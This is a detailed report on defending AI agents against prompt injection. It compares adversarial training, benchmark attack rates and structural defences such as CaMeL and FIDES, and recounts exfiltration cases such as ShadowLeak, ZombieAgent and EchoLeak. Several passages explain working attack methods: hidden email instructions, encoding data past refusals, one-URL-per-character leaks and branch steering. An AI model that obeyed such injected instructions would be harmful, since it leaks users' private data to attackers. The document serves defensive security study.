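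This method differs from most of the training defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, which relied largely on attacks prepared in advance. The researchers observe that, in image recognition, only defences that generate new attacks during training have produced meaningful robustness. OpenAI found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI used many defenders.

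The first advantage is that training can cover attacks nobody has listed, which no denylist could do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training and tested the model on those. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case.

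Training can also build on each newly discovered attack. OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, and successive models have become harder to attack. The clearest gain is against text that imitates the model's reasoning, which exploits the kind of role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

Finally, retraining leaves all of the application's features in place, and the training reward encourages the model to keep completing tasks, but it does not always succeed. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training, with no attack present. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut this to 15.5%. PIPETTE's full training method, which also rewards or penalises individual words in the agent's output, left it at 41.2%. Training can therefore preserve performance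 on ordinary tasks, but developers have to measure it as well as resistance to attacks.

There is persuasive evidence that training GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red reduces the number of successful attacks. The evidence is weaker for attackers unlike GPT-Red, because OpenAI also used GPT-Red for much of the testing. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a separate set written by people, but that set was static. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

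### Success rates for recent models

The Fable 5.1 system card, from September 2026, gives results for several numbers of attempts. They come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
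| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. The rate also varies by type of task. For Fable 5.1, it was 4.1% after 15 attempts when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

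These rates are low, but the attacks came from a fixed set, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. Attacks tailored to a model usually work better on it, so Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions had not targeted. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that no model in the table faced attacks written for it.

In OpenAI's adaptive test of GPT-5.6, GPT-Red could try drafts on the model before submitting an attack, and its success rate was below 4%. This figure is an average across attempts, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 15-attempt figures. If the rate were exactly 4% and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 34%. The test left out the protections that OpenAI builds around the model, which would make a real attack harder.

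Outside researchers have reported much higher attack success rates for older models. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) allowed an adaptive attacker about ten queries per task. The attacker succeeded in 86.7% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models are probably more robust, but the gap between these figures and Anthropic's may also reflect differences between the attackers.

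How often attacks on Meta SecAlign succeed can depend heavily on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues broke it 96% of the time, but He and colleagues measured an attack success rate of only 12.5% with a small attacking model and up to 248 attempts per task. The two tests also differed in other ways, and the model in the second had an attack success rate of only 17.5% with no defence. In the same kind of test, on three models, attacks on He and colleagues' own defence succeeded 10% of the time or less. Their attackers had no instructions for defeating it, however, so a more determined attacker might succeed more often.

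Vendors can also combine defences. Many of Anthropic's products use detectors to check tool results before the model acts on them. Claude Code's default mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. If each layer independently missed 10% of attacks, 1% would get through. That figure is optimistic, because an attacker can keep revising the text until it passes every layer. Nasr and colleagues found that such adaptive attacks could defeat a model and several detectors together. An operator who can't accept even one successful attack, perhaps because the agent can transfer money, also needs limits enforced outside the model.

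## Structural defences

A structural defence limits what an application can do, regardless of what the model reads or outputs. The test is whether the guarantee would still hold if an attacker wrote the model's entire output. Retraining the model fails this test, because the test assumes that the training has failed. An email assistant passes if its code can send messages only to the user's own address. An attacker could still fill the user's inbox with false messages, but could not use the assistant to email the user's messages to anyone else.

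### Parameterised queries and prompts

The parameterised query, the standard remedy for SQL injection, is a structural defence. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the user's text, so the text can't change that structure and the developer doesn't have to predict what an attacker might type. A prompt doesn't separate commands from user text in this way, and David C describes detectors, training and markers as attempts to overlay such a separation on a technology that has none.

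David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can normally fix such a program, but David C argues that a language model will always be open to these tricks. He therefore recommends using safeguards that contain no model to limit what it can do. One rule, taken from an online discussion, would reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

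Parameterised queries still help when a model supplies only a value, such as an order number. They can't help when the model writes the whole query, because the attacker then controls the command as well as the data. In that case the database has to restrict what the query can do, for example by running it under an account with read-only access to two tables.

A structural fix also does little good until developers use it by default. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but according to David C, attacks peaked only around 2010 and became rare after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

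### Limits on tools, code and connections

The most complete defence is to remove the dangerous operation. If an application has no function that deletes files, nothing the model writes can call one. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who propose extending this idea to whole agents by deliberately preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. But removal protects only against the operation removed. For example, Anthropic decided to retire Claude Dispatch, but Weizman says the same attack works through two other features.

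If the application has to run code the model writes, a sandbox can limit what that code reaches. Suppose the table application's interpreter runs in a container that holds a copy of the spreadsheet and has no network connection. An attacker who controls the code can corrupt the copy or return a wrong answer, but cannot reach the rest of the server unless the container has a flaw. The attacker can also read anything else the operator puts in the container, such as a password.

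A permission check at the sink compares each requested operation with what the user may do. The check has to take the user's identity from the login session, because if the model supplies it as an argument, an attacker can get the model to supply a different one. A correctly built check stops a customer from using a support chatbot to read another customer's orders. It does less against indirect injection, where the attacker wants to misuse the victim's own permissions.

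Restricting outgoing connections limits where data can go. A firewall rule might let the agent reach the company's own servers and nothing else. The rule also has to cover connections that don't look like messages, because a browser that loads an image from a web address sends that address to whoever runs the site. ChatGPT restricts links to deal with this problem.

All four limits apply to everything the agent does, which makes them hard to use when the dangerous operation is also the useful one. An email assistant, for example, has to read strangers' messages and send replies. A system that separates planning from reading and tracks where each piece of data came from can allow some of those replies and block others.

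### Separating planning from reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores each of the quarantined model's answers under a name, such as "email summary 1", so the privileged model can instruct the software to display an answer without receiving its text.

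Even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model's output, the application will call only the tools that the privileged model chose. This guarantee depends on keeping the attacker's text away from the privileged model, so it no longer holds if the user copies a hostile email into the request.

The pattern also does not protect the arguments of tool calls. If the privileged model calls a tool to email Bob at an address the quarantined model looked up, an attacker who controls the lookup can choose where the email goes. Google DeepMind researchers identified this weakness in 2025 and designed CaMeL to fix it.

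### CaMeL

CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model, having seen only the request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
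2. CaMeL's interpreter starts to run the program. It fetches the email and labels the contents as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

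Now suppose an attacker wrote the last email and hid two instructions in it. The first, to delete the inbox, has no effect because the program contains no step that deletes anything. The second tells the model to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model may follow it, and under the Dual LLM pattern alone the reminder would then go to the attacker, but CaMeL stops at the fourth step.

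The labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, record a value's sources and who may read it. Policies use no model to decide whether to allow a tool call. Each policy is a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

The protection depends on how good the policy is. In the example, an attacker who knew another trusted address could still divert the reminder to the wrong colleague. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's statement that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly because users have to write and maintain the policies.

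A policy that examines one call at a time also can't easily express a rule about the whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires its agent to open a ticket for each incident and to resolve or escalate it before finishing. Before any tool runs, their extension, CaMeLoT, maps the program's possible steps and uses a model checker to examine every path for violations. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which can repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops in a way that can block some safe programs but doesn't hide potential violations.

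Researchers have also extended CaMeL to teams of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) traces an injection from a database to the agent that queries it, and then to an orchestrator. Both agents receive the injected text as the output of a tool, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted each time. An agent that received the text as its instructions would not have this protection.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also uses labels and a quarantined model. Its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing a complete program in advance. FIDES hides a tool's result from the planner only when the result is less trusted or more confidential than what the planner has already seen.

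Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how the second rule works in an email assistant. Alex asks the assistant to answer his unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who would like to know the figures but isn't authorised to see them. Once the assistant has read both, the readers of anything it writes are:

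{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The assistant therefore can't send its reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the calculation would have given {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could have sent the reply. Nobody in this example is attacking the system, so the labels also catch an ordinary mistake by the model.

FIDES can apply two policies before each tool call. The integrity policy allows an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. The confidentiality policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. On its own, this policy would limit what an attacker could learn but would not stop them from taking over the agent.

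Costa and colleagues apply these ideas to a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to someone on Slack. A simple agent would read the emails, making its context untrusted, and a strict integrity policy would then block the message. FIDES stores the emails in one variable, and the quarantined model writes the summary into another. The planner then sends the summary without reading it. A hostile email can still make the summary misleading or empty, but it cannot change who receives it. For this to work, the policy must require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message.

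Some tasks require the planner to use information from the emails. If the user wants a calendar event whenever someone requests a meeting, the planner's next step depends on whether an email contains a request. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and show the planner only that answer, which can't contain instructions to forward the inbox. An attacker who controls the answer can still cause an unwanted event, and can probably choose its details, since the quarantined model extracts those too.

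The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, the numbers of successful injections were:

| Agent | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 152 | 0 |
| Agent that removes tools it doesn't need | 20 | Not tested |
| Agent that never opens hidden variables | 0 | 0 |
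| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Without policy checks, FIDES did no better than an agent that prompted the model to discard unnecessary tools, because the planner could open a hidden variable and continue the task. The policies therefore provide most of FIDES's guarantee, but they also prevent the agent from finishing some legitimate tasks.

The zeros follow partly from how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no attack could arrive through data labelled as trusted. Developers of a real application have to choose the labels without knowing where attacks will come from. The result shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often developers would choose them correctly.

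### Deployments in 2026

Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A public report contains hidden instructions to read a credentials file and post its contents as a comment. The agent can read both, but reading the file makes the agent's context private, and the commenting tool accepts only public data. The framework therefore blocks the comment, or asks a person to approve it, even though the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

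GitHub and Microsoft have also added labels to GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories, and experimental policy checks to the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI. According to Microsoft, the checks cover only selected tools from that server and do not yet support other MCP servers.

The labels in the GitHub server are also broad. The server marks files and issues from private repositories as trusted. If an employee pasted a customer's bug report into a private issue, and an attacker had written that report, the attacker's text would enter the agent's context with a trusted label. Broad labels are a sensible starting point for an experimental feature, but the security of the whole system depends on such labelling choices.

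### Leaks in the tracking

Labels protect data only if the software updates them correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two ways CaMeL can lose track of a secret.

One leak that CaMeL misses involves code that does not run. Suppose a program starts with a public variable set to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so the "yes" is still marked as public, although it reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email that depends on the variable.

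The other leak is in the loop that runs CaMeL's interpreter and retries after a failure. This loop does not track labels. If a policy blocks an attempt only when part of the secret has a certain value, the block reveals one bit of the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

Both leaks need a particular kind of program, and in CaMeL the privileged model writes the program without seeing the attacker's text, so the leaks are harder to exploit than an ordinary prompt injection. But because of them, CaMeL's protection of secrets would fail the test of a structural defence if the attacker also controlled the privileged model.

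FIDES permits some leaks by design. It guarantees that confidential data does not flow directly to anyone unauthorised to read it, but an observer who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about that data. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because the agent could hardly use a tool whose effects an outsider might see after reading anything secret. Garby and colleagues accept that this choice is defensible, but object that an auditor examining a particular run can't tell an intended exception from a real leak.

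Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label and any exception has to appear explicitly in the code. They proved its guarantee in the proof checker Lean, and the proof covers the interpreter that runs the agent. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof rules out information flows that the labels and policies forbid. It can't show that those labels and policies are the right ones, and like many such proofs, it doesn't rule out a program leaking information by failing to finish.

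### A check that inspects its input

A check on a file path is hard to classify. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, has a tool that writes files to a chosen folder. Before version 1.11.1, the tool joined the folder's name to whatever file name it received, so a name containing steps up to a parent folder could place the file elsewhere. The fixed version resolves the full path to its actual location and writes the file only if that location is inside the folder. Garware observed a violation in version 1.11.0 and none in 1.11.1.

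The new check is sanitisation by the usual definition, because it reads text and rejects some of it. It also passes the test of a structural defence, because any file name an attacker chooses either leads to a location inside the folder or is refused. The check tests where the file will go rather than whether its name looks malicious.

MLflow's patches searched file paths for dots that would lead to a parent folder, but attackers found other ways to write the dots. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for connecting models to software, may have had a similar problem. JDP Security (2026) reports six ways around the framework's fix for a path flaw, and attributes them to separate filters that did not first convert the path to a standard form and restrict it to a fixed folder.

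It makes sense to classify a defence by what its guarantee depends on rather than by whether it reads text. CrewAI's check is structural if it resolves the path exactly as the file system does, nothing changes the location between the check and the write, and every write goes through the check. If an attacker can replace a folder with a symbolic link just after the check, the file may still end up outside the allowed directory.

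An operator can remove most of these conditions by running the tool in a container that can access only one folder. The operating system then enforces the limit on every write, including writes from code whose developer forgot the check. Sanitisation and structural defence differ partly in degree, and the container is closer to the structural end.

### How structural defences fail

Structural defences can still fail when an attacker finds a route around them, or when they allow something harmful.

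Two web addresses in LangFlow let attackers run code without logging in or using a language model. The first checked Python code for users, and the developers required a login there after a report in 2025 (CVE-2025-3248). According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the second still let strangers run code in versions before 1.9.0. It was meant to let the public run workflows stored on the server, but it also accepted new workflows from visitors and passed any Python code in them to `exec`.

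NVD treats the two flaws as distinct, but both broke the rule that strangers must not run code on the server, so the later flaw was another way to break the same rule. The login requirement worked where the developers had added it, but they could not simply repeat it at the address with the later flaw, which was meant to be public. The researcher who found that flaw explains on HackerNoon that the real fix is to stop the address from accepting workflows, so that visitors can run only those already on the server.

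Agents can also give attackers access that developers thought they had blocked. Programs often trust connections from the same machine because outsiders normally can't make them. But a browsing agent on that machine can, so a malicious web page may be able to use the agent to reach a privileged program. Microsoft (2026) found an attack of this kind during the development of AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents. The affected code never appeared in a release on the Python Package Index, from which most users would install the program.

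In the GitHub attack that prompted Microsoft's work on labels, a malicious user opened an issue in a public repository and asked for information from a private one. The victim's agent had access to both, so it could read the private repository and post the information in a comment on the public issue. A firewall that let the agent connect only to GitHub would have allowed every step, because the attacker could read the data on GitHub itself. Blocking the attack requires a rule that distinguishes public from private repositories, as the labels do.

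Langroid's permissive mode was meant to isolate code within Python, but code could escape this sandbox because Python restored the functions that Langroid had tried to remove. Garware later confirmed that a message could reach the vulnerable function through Langroid's normal processing, without any special access.

PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)* explains that Semantic Kernel let the model call a function that downloaded files on the host machine. Even a strong sandbox can't contain a function that runs outside it. In the other vulnerability, the framework called Python's eval on stored data that an attacker could influence. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this with a single prompt that opened the calculator program on the computer running the agent, a customary way to show that an attacker could have run anything.

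Of the 470 OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, 39 concerned the container around the agent's tools, and 16 of those were critical or high in severity. They found that OpenClaw never enforced the isolation itself, so the strength of that isolation depended on the container's settings. Some of those settings, including which folders to share and which network to use, came from the agent's own tool calls. This sandbox fails the test at the start of this section because the model can help configure it.

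FIDES can fail in the same way. In Microsoft's release, a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, which is the least restrictive combination. A developer who adds a tool for reading web pages and forgets the label has no protection against what those pages contain. Microsoft lists this as a limitation and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted.

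**Harm through permitted actions.** *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model has no access to the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for whatever might appear there. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. A quarantined model describes what is on the screen, and its description determines which branch runs.

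An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, many plans include a step to close a cookie notice. The attacker puts a fake notice inside an advertisement, the quarantined model returns the fake notice's location, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's website while following the plan exactly.

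A policy like CaMeL's can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a point on the screen has no fixed meaning and might close a notice or delete an account. Foerster and colleagues therefore left such policies out, and considered comparing the model's report with the page's underlying code or with a second model's output. They designed an attack to exploit the weaknesses of each method, and expect any such defence to be probabilistic.

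Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, had a simpler flaw. It ran any of nine built-in tasks in response to a click without checking that the click came from the user. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that another extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The short list of tasks limited what an attacker could do, but some of them could still expose private data. The extension could check whether a click is real without judging any text, so this flaw should be much easier to fix than branch steering.

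### Whether these failures are easier to fix

Structural defences often fail more narrowly than filters do, because a forbidden shell command can be written in more ways than anyone can list. LangFlow's developers can list every route by which a visitor's code could reach exec. Once the public address stops accepting workflows, an attacker can't reopen that route by rewording the attack. A reviewer can find the remaining routes by reading the source code, without guessing what attackers will type.

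However, a finite list can still be long. OpenClaw connects to messaging services through 15 adapters, each of which verified message senders separately, so a mistake in one could recur in the others. PraisonAI needed four successive fixes for the way it loads code, and any new feature can add another unguarded path.

Developers can reduce this problem by putting the check in one place that every path has to pass through. CaMeL's interpreter does this for tool calls, since a program has no other way to call a tool. OpenClaw instead spread its checks over many layers and functions, and Suwansathit and colleagues consider this the main reason a fix in one layer often fails to stop attacks that combine several layers. A central check is also easier to test, because a tester can send it hostile requests without first getting a model to produce them.

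Loose configurations are probably the easiest failures to fix permanently. If unlabelled tools counted as untrusted, a forgotten label would interrupt the agent instead of exposing it. Sandbox escapes are less predictable. Removing a function that runs outside the sandbox closes that route permanently, but a sandbox that tries to isolate code within Python has to account for every object through which the code might reach a dangerous function. Langroid's two failures suggest that this is nearly as difficult as filtering. A container or a separate machine is a better boundary, though it can also have bugs.

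Harm done through permitted actions may have no permanent fix. Whether a click, a summary or a message to a trusted colleague is harmful depends on its meaning, and software that judges meaning is open to the same kinds of deception as the model. Structural defences still help because they reduce the number of actions that need this judgement. In CaMeL's email example, an attacker who could have deleted the inbox before the defence was added can now only try to divert one reminder to another trusted address.

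These arguments rest on how the defences work and on individual cases that were reported because something went wrong. None of these studies compares how long filters and structural fixes last against equally determined attackers. Still, the cases give reason to expect structural fixes to last longer when an application has few paths to a dangerous operation and a clear rule for when to allow it. A coding agent that runs commands on a developer's own computer often lacks both.

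## Repeated fixes for data leaks through links

An assistant that can read private data and open web addresses can leak that data through the addresses it opens, because the website's server receives each full address and usually records it. If an attacker gets an email assistant to add the user's phone number to the end of a link and open it, the attacker can read the number in the server's log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background while the application loads an image or previews a link.

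The request can come from the user's computer or the vendor's servers. If the assistant puts an image link in its answer, the user's browser loads the image automatically. An assistant with a browsing tool can also open the address from the vendor's servers, where the security software of the user's employer can't detect the request.

The invariant is that no private data leaves in a web address unless the user agrees. A fix can restore this invariant without stopping prompt injection if it closes every route the data could take. Many fixes remove only one technique, such as a particular way of writing a link, and leave the route open. The cases below are well known because a fix failed or was never made, so they show how such fixes fail but not how often. Vendors made most of the fixes on their own servers, and the dates come mainly from the researchers who reported the flaws.

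### ChatGPT's first link check

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported leaks through images to OpenAI in early 2023 and found little interest in fixing them, according to his Embrace The Red blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He sent the same report to Microsoft, which fixed its Bing chatbot that May with a Content Security Policy, a list of sites the browser may load images from.

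OpenAI added a check called url_safe in December 2023. Before ChatGPT displayed a link or image, the check sent the address to OpenAI's servers to determine whether it was safe. Rehberger found ways around the check and found that the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS did not use it.

The security company Tenable reported another bypass on 10 December 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) explains that the check always accepted addresses at bing.com. Links in Bing's search results are bing.com addresses that redirect to the listed site, and the check did not examine where they redirected. Anyone whose site appeared in Bing therefore had an approved link to it.

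Bing's links are static, so an attacker can't add data to them. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes how researchers got around this by having Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT then displayed the links in the order that spelled out the private text.

It is unclear when this bypass stopped working. Tenable last asked for an update on 4 March 2025, and its advisory listed the flaw as unresolved. Rehberger writes that changes around August 2025 stopped the similar bypasses he had presented. In November 2025, however, Tenable reported that several of its demonstrations still worked in ChatGPT 5, but did not say when it had tested them.

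Tenable also got past a second protection. ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and SearchGPT had no access to the user's stored memories or conversation. But unlike the privileged model in Willison's Dual LLM pattern, ChatGPT read SearchGPT's answers as part of the conversation. A hostile page could make SearchGPT end its answer with instructions, and ChatGPT followed them when the user sent the next message.

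A related flaw let a link open ChatGPT and submit a prompt of the attacker's choice. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), the company reported the flaw on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI announced on 30 April that every user had the fix. Six days later, Tenable found that the attack still worked. OpenAI reported further changes on 11 July, including protection against automatic submission.

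### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Deep Research is a ChatGPT agent that reads sources and writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that began with an email containing instructions hidden from the recipient, for example as white text on a white background. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent found an employee's name and home address in another message, added them to a web address and opened that address.

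The url_safe check restricted the images that ChatGPT displayed, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on the addresses that the agent opened itself. The agent's browsing tool was therefore another way to leak the same data.

At first, the model blocked direct requests to send personal data and sometimes opened the attacker's address without adding anything to it. The researchers then changed the email to ask the agent to encode the data, claiming this was for security. After that change, the attack worked every time they repeated it. Radware thinks the part of the system that opened the address received only what looked like a harmless string of characters.

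Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged the report on 3 September. Radware confirmed that the attack no longer worked, but told SecurityWeek it expected that a good deal of the attack surface was still undiscovered.

After the fix, ChatGPT opened web addresses only exactly as it received them and refused to add anything to them, even when explicitly told to. This stopped ShadowLeak, which relied on building a new address containing the victim's data, as *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains.

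Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the bypass, in which the attacker's email supplied a list of addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The agent found the private text and opened the matching addresses one by one. It never changed an address, so even perfect enforcement of the new rule would not have stopped the attack. Tenable had used the same idea with Bing links, and Rehberger had described it in 2023, well before OpenAI adopted the rule.

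Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. The company that handles OpenAI's bug reports reproduced the attack four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report.

The same report says that OpenAI had tried to stop hostile emails from planting lasting instructions by preventing ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat that had already used a connected account such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still consult its memory first and the account afterwards. Radware used a shared file to store an instruction in memory telling ChatGPT to read a particular email before every answer. OpenAI had also barred ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses from memory, but these addresses were in the email.

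### How much a fixed list can carry

When an assistant opens one of *N* addresses, its choice gives the attacker log₂ *N* bits of information. With 36 addresses, for the letters and digits, each request carries log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. An 11-character name contains 11 × 5.2, or about 57 bits, so it needs 11 requests. The attacker can reduce that number by supplying more addresses, for example one for every pair of characters:

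| Addresses supplied | Bits per request | Requests for an 11-character name |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 57 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 11 |
| 1,296 (every pair) | 10.3 | 6 |
| 46,656 (every group of three) | 15.5 | 4 |

Before the fix, a single request could carry both the employee's whole name and home address. To send just the name in one request from a fixed list, the attacker would need 36¹¹ web addresses, or about 130 quadrillion. OpenAI's first fix greatly reduced how much data each request could carry, but it did not limit the number of requests. Short secrets also remained easy to steal, since a six-digit login code contains about 20 bits and needs only four requests from a list of 36 addresses.

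The requests may arrive out of order, and a program that has recently opened an address may reuse its saved copy instead of contacting the server again. As a defense, Rehberger suggests having the agent save pages for a few minutes or preventing it from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either measure would interfere with a list that has one address per letter, because most names repeat a letter. But Radware had already solved the ordering problem by supplying a separate address for each character at each position. An 11-character name needs 396 addresses under this scheme, and the agent never opens the same one twice.

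### What OpenAI's later rule guarantees

After ZombieAgent, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it directly, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. On 28 January 2026, OpenAI described how the index works. A crawler explores the public web, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' accounts or conversations. The agent can automatically open any address that exactly matches one in the index. Otherwise, the agent looks for another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

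OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites instead but said it would not be enough, because trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list would produce so many warnings that users might learn to click through them. Tenable's bypass relied on a redirect from a trusted site.

OpenAI's stated guarantee is only that the agent should not quietly leak a user's data "through the URL itself". An address that was public before the conversation began is very unlikely to contain that user's secrets. This rules out ShadowLeak, because no crawler would have found an address containing the victim's encoded details. It also rules out ZombieAgent's list if the attacker created the addresses for the attack and never published them.

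But the rule does not stop an attacker from using addresses that are already in the index. Rehberger points out that someone with a large website probably already has 36 indexed pages and could assign a character to each. None of those addresses contains private data, but each choice the agent makes among them can leak one character, or about 5.2 bits. He notes that OpenAI acknowledges this possibility in its technical paper. He had not tested the attack recently, so this is an argument about the design, not a demonstrated bypass. He still considers the rule a significant improvement.

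The rule also doesn't stop a page from misleading the model, or a user from proceeding despite the warning. Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check or use it, as happened with the macOS and iOS apps. In a separate article, OpenAI says the protection also covers pages and bookmarks opened in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research.

Users who want stronger protection can turn off the features that make these requests. According to Bharat Threat Feed (2026), OpenAI launched an optional Lockdown Mode on 6 June 2026 that disables live browsing, Deep Research, Agent Mode, images from the web and file downloads. Hostile instructions can still reach the model, but there are far fewer ways for them to send data out.

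### Microsoft's Copilot assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about an organisation's emails, meetings and files. Copilot Personal is a separate product for individuals. Researchers have reported leaks in both:

| Attack | Product | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Diagram links | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 2025 | September 2025 |
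| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Date not given | 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Date not given | By 15 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |

Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, which needed only an email, got past each protection in turn. A detector screened incoming text for prompt injection, so the attackers worded the email as an ordinary request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual notation and missed one that gives the address on a separate line. The same notation works for images, which the browser loads without a click. The browser's Content Security Policy blocked images from the attackers' site, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, and this service passed the data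 on.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and links in the missed notation from outside content, but they warn that attackers could encode instructions in other ways. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. This limit is broader because it doesn't depend on how an attacker writes the message.

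About a year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another leak from the same product family. It began with a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot ran as soon as the victim clicked. Microsoft's protection turned any web code in Copilot's answer into plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the attacker's image.

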